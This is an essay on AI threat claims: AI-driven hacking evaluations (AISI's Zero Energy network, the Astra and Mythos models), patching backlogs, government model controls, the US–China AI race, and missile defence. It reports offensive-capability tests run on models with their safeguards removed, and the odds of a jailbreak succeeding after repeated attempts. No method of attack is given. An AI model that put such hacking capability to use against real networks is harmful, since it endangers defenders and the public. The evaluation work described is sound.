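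Unreliable AI is currently a bigger problem for defenders than for attackers. A hacker whose AI fails nine times out of ten can try again, but a hospital cannot accept a defensive AI that occasionally shuts down its own wards. In September, Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), similarly argued that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and he expected AI-enabled attacks to grow as a result (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

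Lohn examined how AI would affect each of the eighteen arguments, plus 48 others about the character of cyber conflict. He concluded that the field is too varied for a single answer, because AI will strengthen some arguments, weaken others and leave some unchanged. He calls his judgements preliminary. Nobody has measured the effects that would have to be added up to show that AI favours attack overall. Even the basic quantities are uncertain, since published estimates of what an offensive operation costs differ by a factor of a million.

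### Breaking into a hardened network

It is easier to test whether AI attackers can reach their targets. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) gives results from AISI's hardest test so far, a simulated network called Zero Energy for an imaginary company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building the network with a security firm, followed many standard defensive practices and had the NCSC review the design. Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, it had no weak route deliberately left for models to find.

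AISI tested three models from OpenAI. Constantin (2026) reports the times and costs in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July. No model had beaten even AISI's small, weakly defended network until Mythos Preview did in April. The Astra models applied known techniques, but they also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its test networks before. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, said the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

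Twelve successes in a row are good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra usually succeeds on this network. If its true success rate there were below about 78%, it would succeed twelve times in a row less than one time in twenty. But the test doesn't show how often the model would succeed against other companies. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists further limits. A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, as if an attacker were already inside the network. The network was also smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search.

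The most important limit is that the network had automated security controls but no security team to watch for intruders and remove them. AISI therefore did not test whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or do real damage.

A simple calculation shows how much a security team might matter. Suppose that in each hour the defenders have a 10% chance of noticing the intruder and shutting it out. The chance that an attack lasting h hours succeeds is then at most

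0.9^h

If defenders had a 10% chance of catching an attack in each hour, GPT-6 Astra's median run of 42.6 hours would have about a 1% chance of finishing uncaught. The chance would be 20% for GPT-6.2 Astra's median run of 15.4 hours, and 57% for its fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes. The 10% is invented, and a good team might do much better or a poor one much worse, but a faster attack does leave defenders less time. On a network without defenders, the newer model looks only slightly better than the older one, since both always win. Against people who need several hours to react, it could be far more dangerous. RAF controllers faced the same difficulty in 1940, when a faster raid could use up all the warning time that radar gave them.

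AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because passing a test does not reveal the most a model can do. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes trials on real software and hardware that did reach a ceiling. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14% and 17% at each of these levels. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to difficulty. The results are strong evidence of rapid progress, and also evidence that some targets still withstood the models' attacks.

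OpenAI rates the danger as "Critical", the highest level on its scale. A model meets the definition if it can attack many hardened, critical systems using flaws it found by itself, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a goal. AISI thinks the Zero Energy results support the rating. But a model could meet the definition even if alert defenders stopped most of its attacks, because the definition concerns whether attacks can succeed.

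At $168 a run, anyone who had GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards could afford thousands of attempts for a million dollars. Attackers would hardly be limited by the number of attacks they could launch, as they always were with bombers and ICBMs. But AISI switched off the safeguards that make the public version refuse to help with hacking, so the harm these models do depends heavily on who can get an unrestricted one.

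### What hackers have done with AI so far

Attackers need to find a flaw and then write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. In June, the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview and looked at these two skills separately. Its review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure exploit writing, and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend. The uncertainty was wide, from three to thirteen months, but Epoch AI had little doubt that the jump was real.

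They were less sure about finding flaws. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. These organisations were searching much harder, because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to organisations that searched their own software. The rise may therefore not be due only to a much better model. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as much searching.

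The case of curl, a widely used program that people had already checked with several AI tools, helps to separate the two explanations. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that the model found more than earlier tools had. Other users were more impressed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as good as elite human researchers, though the model found no entirely new class of flaw. Curl may have unusually few flaws, in which case its result shows what happens near the end of the contest Garfinkel and Dafoe describe, when little remains to find.

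In spring, sceptics could reasonably complain that they had to take Anthropic's word for much of this. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a critic who objected that outsiders could not evaluate the model, and who thought that Anthropic was "planting seeds in the hype garden". The podcast host Rob Wiblin said in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that he was "50/50" on the question. AI companies gain when customers think their products are powerful, much as the RAF gained from fear of the bomber. But AISI is a government body with no models to sell, and its results have answered most of the doubts about the model's ability.

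Doubts about harm lasted longer. In September, as Martin notes, software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates for months, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's assessment of 24 November found "a marked rise" since September across several sectors. Attackers were combining automated hacking tools with cheap open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. One such tool reportedly played a part in a break-in at the European Commission.

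Yet the NCSC found that these attackers used no new kinds of weakness. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. It also made them noisy, and so easy to detect, though the agency warned that later tools might be stealthier. The agency judged that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

The NCSC's reassurance is hard to reconcile with a claim that defenders cannot prevent AI attacks, but it covers only the attackers of autumn 2026. Zero Energy followed many of the same good practices, and the Astra models broke into it every time. Both findings can be true if ordinary attackers do not yet have anything as capable as Astra with its safeguards off. If they get it, the reassurance may no longer hold. The agency seems to recognise this. On the day AISI published its results, the NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability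 demands a response* (2026), in which it told all organisations that the new models change their risks.

The security firm VulnCheck counts how many known flaws attackers use. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reported in November that the year's total had passed 100,000, more than double that of 2025, and that the share attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%. The steady share shows that most newly found flaws never hurt anyone, but the number of exploited flaws has still roughly doubled, from under 700 to about 1,400. If attackers could only handle a fixed number of flaws, the share would have fallen by roughly half.

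None of this shows that hacking can decide a war or bring down a country. Lohn observes that cyberattacks have cost a great deal of money but have had weaker military effects, and that they played a limited part in Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Those examples mostly predate the models of 2026. The NCSC's chief now expects AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years, according to NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026). The forecast does not cover how long the power or water would be off, which matters more than the timing for claims of a knock-out blow.

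### The repair backlog

So far, AI has sped up finding software flaws much more than fixing them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found in other people's software. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), VulnCheck counted 217 flaws listed as fixed in the ledger and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. The maintainers had fixed about 4% of the total.

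In the table above, even a rate of one in ten left the attacker with nine flaws out of ten. The comparison is a little unfair, because many of the reports were recent and the maintainers will fix more of them in time. Anthropic also reports flaws privately, so an attacker still has to find them independently. But maintainers of free software are often volunteers, and an AI can produce reports faster than they can read them. Epoch AI thought that the greatest practical value of Mythos Preview might be that it raised few false alarms and was better at identifying serious flaws, since both save maintainers' time.

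A fix also does nothing until people install it. The Record reported that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, had told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates to every kind of system they run. Blank's best argument applies here, because a bank has engineers who can install hundreds of updates in a week, but a small water company may have one person who also has other duties. If maintainers fix 80% of the known flaws and users install 50% of the fixes, only 40% of the flaws are gone from the systems people use. By the formula above, that is too few for defenders to benefit when both sides search more.

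This is a serious weakness, but it differs from the one Baldwin described, which he thought had no remedy. Each flaw here can be fixed, but there are too few people and too little time to apply the fixes. Governments could pay maintainers, companies could replace old systems that nobody updates, and AI models can both find flaws and write fixes, though somebody has to check that a fix does not break the program. Organisations can also limit the harm from attacks they fail to prevent by keeping backups and separating their most important systems from the rest. AISI's test did not measure the effect of any of these steps.

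Engineered pathogens are a harder case than software attacks because a remedy takes much longer to arrive. A software company can send out an update within hours. After Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, nearly eleven months passed before a regulator authorised the first vaccine that had passed a large trial, and most of the world waited longer to receive it. If infections double every week, they will have grown about 20,000-fold by the time even a vaccine that takes 100 days arrives. Nobody can alter the human body to remove the weakness, either. But an attacker would still have to make and release the pathogen, which takes more than good advice from an AI, and masks, ventilation and isolation can slow an outbreak before any vaccine exists. The claim that nobody could prevent such an attack is therefore more plausible than the claim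 that nobody could limit its harm.

### What the warnings have justified

The first response was to restrict who could use the most capable models. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through its Project Glasswing programme, so they could secure their software first. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public with safeguards and keeps a more permissive version for security professionals it has approved.

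The Garfinkel and Dafoe model shows why this might work. If attackers and defenders each find five flaws out of ten, the attackers are left with an average of 2.5 that the defenders have missed. If restrictions hold the attackers to one while the defenders still find five, that average falls to 0.5. Even a temporary head start is worth having if defenders use it to fix the flaws they find.

Critics doubt both how long the head start from a restricted release lasts and who benefits from it. Before the capability jumps of spring 2026, AISI found that open-weight models had been six to ten months behind the frontier in hacking in 2025 and that the gap had since narrowed. AISI cautioned that this did not show whether open-weight models would match the newest models as quickly. If they do, a restricted release gives defenders less than a year. Blank points out that the organisations that need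 longest to repair their systems are rarely the ones that get early access.

Safeguards on public models are also imperfect. OpenAI says that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A refusal rate, like a bomber loss rate, means little unless we know how often the attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, a hacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI watches riskier accounts more closely, so a persistent hacker may lose the account before succeeding.

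The American government then intervened. Supporters of intervention, such as IAPS in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, wanted policymakers to treat AI hacking as a national security risk requiring urgent action. In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that, despite the order's disclaimer, companies now need permission in practice.

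There is a good case for early access, because a competent agency can learn a great deal in a few days. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, about a week before OpenAI launched it. The case for withdrawing a model from everyone is weaker, because defenders lose it too. In the simple model, if both sides find five flaws instead of nine, the number the attacker can still use rises from 0.9 to 2.5. That assumes defenders fix everything they find. If they fix only a tenth, the number falls from 8.19 to 4.75, and a pause for everyone helps. The repair backlog is therefore a better justification for the withdrawal than the power of the model.

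Outsiders cannot tell whether officials reasoned this way. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported in November that the administration would not explain how the arrangement works. Some secrecy is sensible, since details of a dangerous ability could help attackers. But AISI published its success rates, costs and mistakes without publishing a method of attack, and the American government could presumably do the same.

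The latest dispute is about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the government about weaknesses they had found with AI. In early December, *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to pause this research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies' *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, of 5 December, did not announce a pause. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards.

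The difficulty of repair is again the strongest reason for caution. The makers of a flawed program can fix it themselves, but if a standard method of encryption fails, everybody who uses it has to change, which can take years. Governments have had some practice with this. Blank notes that American officials have published new standards to protect against quantum computers. They did so before anyone had a quantum computer able to break the old ones.

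The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), agrees that researchers should disclose such findings carefully but opposes slowing the research. She argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. The NSA also breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it can benefit from keeping a weakness secret. A pause would mostly delay repairs if rivals are likely to find the same weaknesses soon, but it could give everyone time to change to something safer if rivals are years behind. The companies have not published what they found, so for now only they and the government can judge which is more likely.

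## Claims that China is about to overtake the United States in AI

Whether a pause in cryptography research makes sense depends on how far behind America's rivals are. In AI the main rival is China, and for almost ten years politicians, officials and companies have warned that it is about to overtake the United States. Nearly all of them accept that it has not done so yet.

### From a Go match to a "Sputnik moment"

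In May 2017 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie at the board game Go. The Chinese government had told websites not to show the match live. Arthur Herman, a historian at the Hudson Institute think tank in Washington, writes that the defeat spurred Chinese observers and the Communist Party's leaders to act. Within two months the government published a plan for China to become a world leader in AI by 2030.

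Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of an AI race to that plan. The same year, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that his company, OpenAI, needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a machine that can do most mental work as well as people. One official later concluded that Altman had been making a sales pitch.

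The claim became official in 2021 through the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had set up under Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The commission wrote in its opening letter that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". It also wrote, in a passage that appears in ITPro's *US "unprepared" to defend against AI threats*, that China could take the lead within a decade "if current trends do not change". That condition makes the forecast hard to test, because the government went on to change the trends, and the commission's members can credit their own advice if China is still behind in 2031.

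In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called R1, which many commentators described as a Sputnik moment. American Affairs, a policy journal, judges that they overstated DeepSeek's technical advances, but that the shock exposed real complacency about Chinese research. The comparison flatters R1. The Soviet Union put a satellite into orbit before the United States did, whereas R1 came out 130 days after a closed model, one whose owner keeps the weights private, had first reached the same score. That figure comes from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

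In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Lennart Heim forecast in 2025 that China would probably match American models that year. He thought this would matter less than people feared, because America would still own far more computing power. At the end of 2026, the leading Chinese open-weight model was still behind the best American models in public tests.

The language has still become stronger. At a 2026 House hearing described in AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up*, the security analyst Dmitri Alperovitch said that whoever fields the best models on the best infrastructure will probably win "the 21st century". That August, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said that America's military and economic superiority would be in danger if the country did not lead in AI. The Russian state broadcaster Vesti reported his remarks in Aleshin (2026), *В Пентагоне признали, что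 Китай может обогнать США в технологической гонке* ("The Pentagon has admitted that China could overtake the United States in the technology race").

### Anthropic's two scenarios

The best case for worry is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper of 14 May. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Models improve mainly with computing power, and American and allied companies make the best chips.
2. Chinese labs have excellent researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, but too few chips.
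3. They have stayed close by smuggling chips, renting computers abroad and copying American models.
4. AI increasingly helps to build the next AI, so an advantage in computing power will compound.
5. If the United States closes those routes, it could lead by 12 to 24 months in 2028. If it does not, China will be nearly level.

The copying in the third step is called distillation. A lab sends huge numbers of questions to a rival's model and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic says that Chinese labs do this through thousands of fraudulent accounts. As evidence of smuggling, it cites a federal case against three people charged with diverting $2.5 billion in servers to China. It also cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia. This is legal because the export controls cover selling chips but not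 renting them remotely.

Anthropic thinks a few months matter because a government could deploy a new military capability within weeks. It argues that if a Chinese lab had built Mythos Preview first, Beijing would have been the first to use the model's hacking ability. It also expects a close race to make companies on both sides skip safety tests.

In the paper's introduction, Anthropic warns of China "even overtaking America", but in its bad scenario for 2028, Chinese models are "only a few months behind". Anthropic put the American lead in May 2026 at "at least several months", so the scenario looks much like the present. It would be worse in one respect, because the models would be far more capable and a close rival could do more with them. The argument is therefore mostly that a close second is dangerous, which is easier to defend than the claim that China is about to take the lead.

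The evidence on chips can also be read in two ways. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says the gap shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening its export controls, and doubts that controls can preserve a lead. Anthropic in effect attributes the narrowing to leaks in the controls. Tarun Chhabra, its head of national security policy, said in Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* that he thought it "very possible" China would lead if there were no controls. Nobody can observe what would have happened without them, but if Washington closed the leaks and the gap did not widen over the next year or two, Anthropic's explanation would be harder to defend.

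Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticized the paper in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI. He points out that in January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and that the date has now moved to 2028. He jokes that it is always two years away. The joke is less convincing now, because by the end of 2026 a model could break into a hardened network in an afternoon. And a forecast that slips by a year or so may still be roughly right.

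Ding's better objection is that new technology spreads slowly. He studied more than ten technologies with many uses, such as electricity, and found that each took decades to change economies and armies. He also disputes that China would adopt AI faster than America, noting that Chinese businesses have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate. His objection is strong against fears about industry and conventional military power, but weaker against fears about hacking, because a small team of hackers can use a new model without reorganising an army.

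Ding also rejects the idea that the only alternative to American leadership is worldwide authoritarian rule. China could keep pace in AI without other governments becoming more repressive, just as the spread of the internet did not make China or Iran democratic.

### How many months?

Most published estimates put the American lead at between two and nine months. They rarely measure the same thing.

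Raschka's method is the easiest to follow. He takes an open-weight model's score on an index that puts old and new models on one scale, then finds the day a publicly available closed model first scored as high. The best Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. Measured on 3 December, the lag was 93 days, although neither model had changed.

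A lab's measured lag behind the leader grows by a day every day until the lab releases a better model. Suppose a lab releases a model every 100 days, and each is 64 days behind at launch. Its measured lag rises from 64 days to 164, drops back to 64 with the next release, and averages 114. Two careful people measuring the same lab a few months apart could therefore report lags of two months and five months.

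Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. It finds open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones. Since the task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months, the leaders can handle tasks longer by a factor of

2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) = 1.74

| Date | Source | Estimated lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Asia Society | 2 to 3 months | "Recent market data" |
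| 2026 | Yusuf Mahmood, at the House hearing | about 7 months | What he called the general view |
| Summer 2026 | Chhabra, Anthropic | 6 to 9 months, or about 18 without distillation | Company's judgement |
| Summer 2026 | Sasha Baker, OpenAI | about 6 months | Her "best guess" |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | 4.4 months | Length of tasks, open against closed models |
| 3 December 2026 | Raschka | 93 days | Test scores, best open-weight model |

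The last two rows compare open models with closed ones, which is not quite the same as comparing China with America. Open models include American ones, the best of which, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Some Chinese companies have also begun to keep their best models closed, so a survey of open-weight models misses those.

The measured gap also depends on the test. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using one set of tests for the whole history, because each test suits only the models of its period. Once a test becomes easy, leaders and followers all score near the top and the gap seems to vanish.

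None of these figures shows that China is about to move ahead, but someone could extract that forecast from Mozilla's. It finds that the task length for open models doubles every 3.9 months, faster than for closed ones. They are 0.8 of a doubling behind, so if both trends continued they would draw level in

0.8 ÷ (1 ÷ 3.9 − 1 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 11 months

That would be in the late summer of 2027. The American estimators of 1957 made their largest errors with this sort of projection, and distillation is another reason to distrust it here. Chhabra notes that distillation keeps a lab behind the frontier, since it can only copy what already exists. If copying explains much of the fast growth, the growth should slow as the followers get close.

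### What can be counted

Chips are the easiest part of the AI race to count. David Feith says in a paper on the Hudson Institute's website that Nvidia's leading AI chips are five to eight times as powerful as the best from Huawei, its main Chinese rival. He also cites an estimate that in 2026 the United States would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million of one advanced Nvidia chip, and Huawei the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000. On that estimate, the United States would make 43 to 111 times as much computing power as Huawei. Anthropic instead uses a comparison between Huawei and Nvidia, in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

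These figures cover only what Huawei makes, and Chinese labs use much more than that. Anthropic cites a study which found that even under tighter restrictions, America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. That lead is still large but far smaller than the lead in production, presumably because China already has many foreign chips. Nobody outside China knows how many more it smuggles or rents.

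Private spending also suggests that the United States is ahead. According to Transformer, the Chinese developer Zhipu has raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Yet Alexandr Wang, then head of the American company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. His claim seems implausible unless he was leaving out most private spending.

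Spending also reflects each side's goals. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, by Kyle Chan, describes Chinese developers as competing on other measures of progress, namely efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI, and the government has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power for a single effort. This is some evidence against a crash programme, but it is not conclusive. Chhabra points out that the Politburo has held a session on AI, and plans can change.

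Unreleased models are much harder to assess. Anyone can download Kimi and test it, which nobody could do with a Soviet missile, but a Chinese lab's best private model may be months ahead of its public one. American companies also hold back strong models, so comparing only public models could make the American lead look too large or too small.

It is even harder to judge which country leads in military use of AI. Defense News' *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports one Taiwan-based analyst's view that China may have passed the United States in AI for drone swarms. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* calls a lead of three to six months "effectively meaningless" in military terms, because armed forces take years to absorb AI.

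That conclusion doesn't quite follow. Suppose America leads by L months, its forces need a months to put a new model to use, and China's need b. American forces then have the capability to themselves for

L + b − a

months. If both sides take three years, a six-month lead still gives America six months alone. But if American forces take 36 months and Chinese forces 24, the answer is minus six, and China has the capability first despite having the worse model. What matters is the difference between the two delays, which could easily be larger than any lead in the table. Anthropic fears that China will be the faster adopter, Ding thinks it will be the slower one, and test scores cannot decide between them.

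### A new missile gap?

Several writers have compared the alarm to the one Kennedy raised. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2022, before ChatGPT, made the comparison. It accepts that China is a real threat, but criticizes "frothier warnings" about an AI gap when America and its allies dominated chips, research and talent. It also cites the engineer Missy Cummings, who argues that a country can easily fake advances in AI and so lure its rivals into chasing something that may be impossible. Khrushchev did this with missiles, and a country could do it more easily with weapons that only it has seen than with AI models that anyone can download.

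RAND's *Beyond the 'Mine Shaft Gap'* (2023) lists AI among supposed gaps with China, along with hypersonic missiles and microelectronics. Its title comes from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which a general worries that the Soviets will have better mine shafts to shelter in after a nuclear war. *Do We Have an AI Gap?*, a column on Techstrong.ai, calls "AI gap" a rallying cry that "conveniently justifies ballooning AI budgets". Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, has warned against repeating the errors of the bomber and missile gaps. His warning carries some weight because he was the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which stood to gain from fears of an AI gap.

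In *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, Ben Vagle (2026) disputes the narrower claim that China will win the AI race if America paces its development. He argues that people who say this misread what Beijing can do. The figures on chips are the strongest support for his view.

The comparison has one large flaw. In 1960 the alarmists said that the Soviet Union was ahead or would be within a year or so, and satellites showed that it was not. Most of today's alarmists say that America leads but may lose its lead, usually adding that this will happen unless Washington follows their advice. Counting Chinese chips or models cannot refute that forecast, because they already agree that America is ahead by those counts.

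One exception is a Daily Caller (2025) article, which claimed that China "is winning" in the platforms that define the AI era. Its examples were ByteDance in social media and the shopping companies SHEIN and Temu. These companies are successful, but their success is weak evidence of who has the best models.

### What the claim has supported

The 2021 commission, NSCAI, wanted the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI. Its *Final Report Executive Summary* warned that the programme "will be expensive". The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, still a tiny part of a defence budget of over $800 billion. Scale AI and Palantir, which makes data software for armed forces, had lobbied for the increase, and both won large contracts.

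Export controls have probably mattered more. The first Trump administration restricted exports of the machines that make advanced chips. In October 2022 the Biden administration added broad limits on selling the chips themselves. Several officials who worked on those limits had come from the commission or from research centres that shared its concerns.

Companies have also used the claim to argue against regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that limits on uses such as facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors. In 2024 a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said that a California bill requiring safety tests on powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill, though opponents had also objected to it for other reasons.

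If such a rule made every American model wait two months for testing, the public lead would shrink by two months once, not every year, because each release would be delayed by the same amount. A six-month lead would become a four-month lead. The loss would be smaller if Chinese labs rely on copying, since they would have to wait as well. But Kimi K3.1 Pro came out only 64 days after the American model it matched, and on that measure a two-month delay would have used up nearly all of the lead. Vagle's argument therefore holds easily if Chhabra's estimate is right, but only barely if Raschka's is the relevant one. Rules that slowed the research as well as the release would shrink the lead further every year.

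Those who use the claim disagree about what follows from it. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chips. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the controls "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser, argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. OpenAI mentioned China more than thirty times in its advice to the Trump administration, to support proposals ranging from faster data centre construction to looser copyright rules.

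Each company's policy suits its business, but there are also honest reasons to disagree. If AI will transform national power within two or three years, it makes sense to deny China chips now and accept that it will build its own industry later. If the change takes decades, as Ding expects, the controls may bring little benefit before China replaces the chips it can't buy. People who agree that China may overtake the United States could therefore support either policy, depending on how soon they expect AI to transform national power.

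### The same fear in Beijing

On 23 November 2026, *The New York Times* published a review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Chinese military researchers worry AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that the United States could cut its nuclear decision time from 15–30 minutes to "90 seconds or less".

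China now faces the problem Wohlstetter described for the United States. It has about 620 nuclear warheads, against some 1,800 that the United States has deployed, and relies on a force that can survive a first strike and retaliate. Shanahan writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI able to find submarines reliably could weaken a country's confidence that it can retaliate.

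An attacker would need AI to be extraordinarily good at finding and destroying hidden missiles. If China hides 100 missiles and American forces have a 90% chance of finding and destroying each one, about ten survive. To have an even chance of destroying all 100, American forces would need a 99.3% chance against each. AI may greatly improve on the coalition's poor record against Iraq's mobile Scuds in 1991, but the Chinese studies are evidence of their authors' fears rather than of American capabilities.

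China is responding much as the United States did in the 1960s. It has built about 320 silos in its northern deserts, it test-launched a long-range missile from a submarine in July, and forecasters widely expect it to have about 1,000 warheads by 2030. It had other reasons to expand its arsenal, so AI can explain only part of this. But the American lead in chips adds to the worry, as the analyst Jacob Stokes told the *Times*. In Anthropic's good scenario for 2028, an "overwhelming AI advantage" deters aggression. Chinese planners who already doubt that their missiles would survive may see the same advantage as preparation for a first strike, and respond by building more missiles or planning to launch them sooner.

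## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

China is digging silos partly because it cannot count on shooting down American missiles. No other country can count on stopping a large ICBM attack either, almost seventy years after the first ICBM flew. The famous claim that such an attack is unstoppable has therefore held up, which weakens any argument that uses the bomber and the missile gap to dismiss warnings about AI.

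### The claim that held up

People remember Baldwin's sentence and the missile gap largely because both turned out to be exaggerated, and writers on threat inflation look for inflated threats. Two cases chosen that way can show how an exaggeration arises and what evidence corrects it, but not what share of alarming claims are exaggerated.

Some reassuring forecasts have failed too. Spadilliero (2026) quotes a 1995 American estimate that North Korea was unlikely to obtain the technology for an operational ICBM. In 1998 North Korea tested a three-stage missile, and it now has ICBMs that can reach the United States.

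In his 1958 speech, Kennedy was wrong about how many missiles the Soviets would have, but right that nothing could yet stop one. In 1967 McNamara announced a limited defence against Chinese missiles, because he thought the Soviets could easily overwhelm even a larger one. A later version, with nuclear-armed interceptors, opened in North Dakota in 1975 and closed within months. In the 1980s Ronald Reagan proposed a far more ambitious shield, but the United States never built it.

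The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) puts US spending on missile defence since 1957 at about $400 billion in 2020 dollars, and finds that no system has proved effective against a realistic ICBM attack. The current system has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. Its interceptors hit their targets in 11 of 20 scripted tests between 1999 and 2024. In every successful test, the organisers had picked a time when the sun would light the target brightly against a dark background.

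Commanders would fire four or five interceptors at each object that might be a warhead. If each had a 55% chance of hitting, and their failures were independent, four would stop a warhead 96% of the time. The chance of stopping ten warheads would be

0.96¹⁰ ≈ 66%

so even then there would be about one chance in three of losing a city. The real odds are probably worse. In space a light balloon follows the same path as a warhead, and at four interceptors per object, one missile with ten balloons would use up the whole stock. Nor would the failures be independent, since interceptors that cannot tell a balloon from a warhead would all miss for the same reason.

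In January 2025 President Trump ordered a shield, which he soon named Golden Dome, against every kind of missile attack, including from Russia and China. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in May 2026 that it would cost $1.2 trillion over twenty years. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026), most of the money would go to 7,800 satellites, enough to engage ten ICBMs launched at nearly the same time. Breaking Defense quotes the CBO's warning that a full-scale Russian or Chinese attack could still overwhelm the system.

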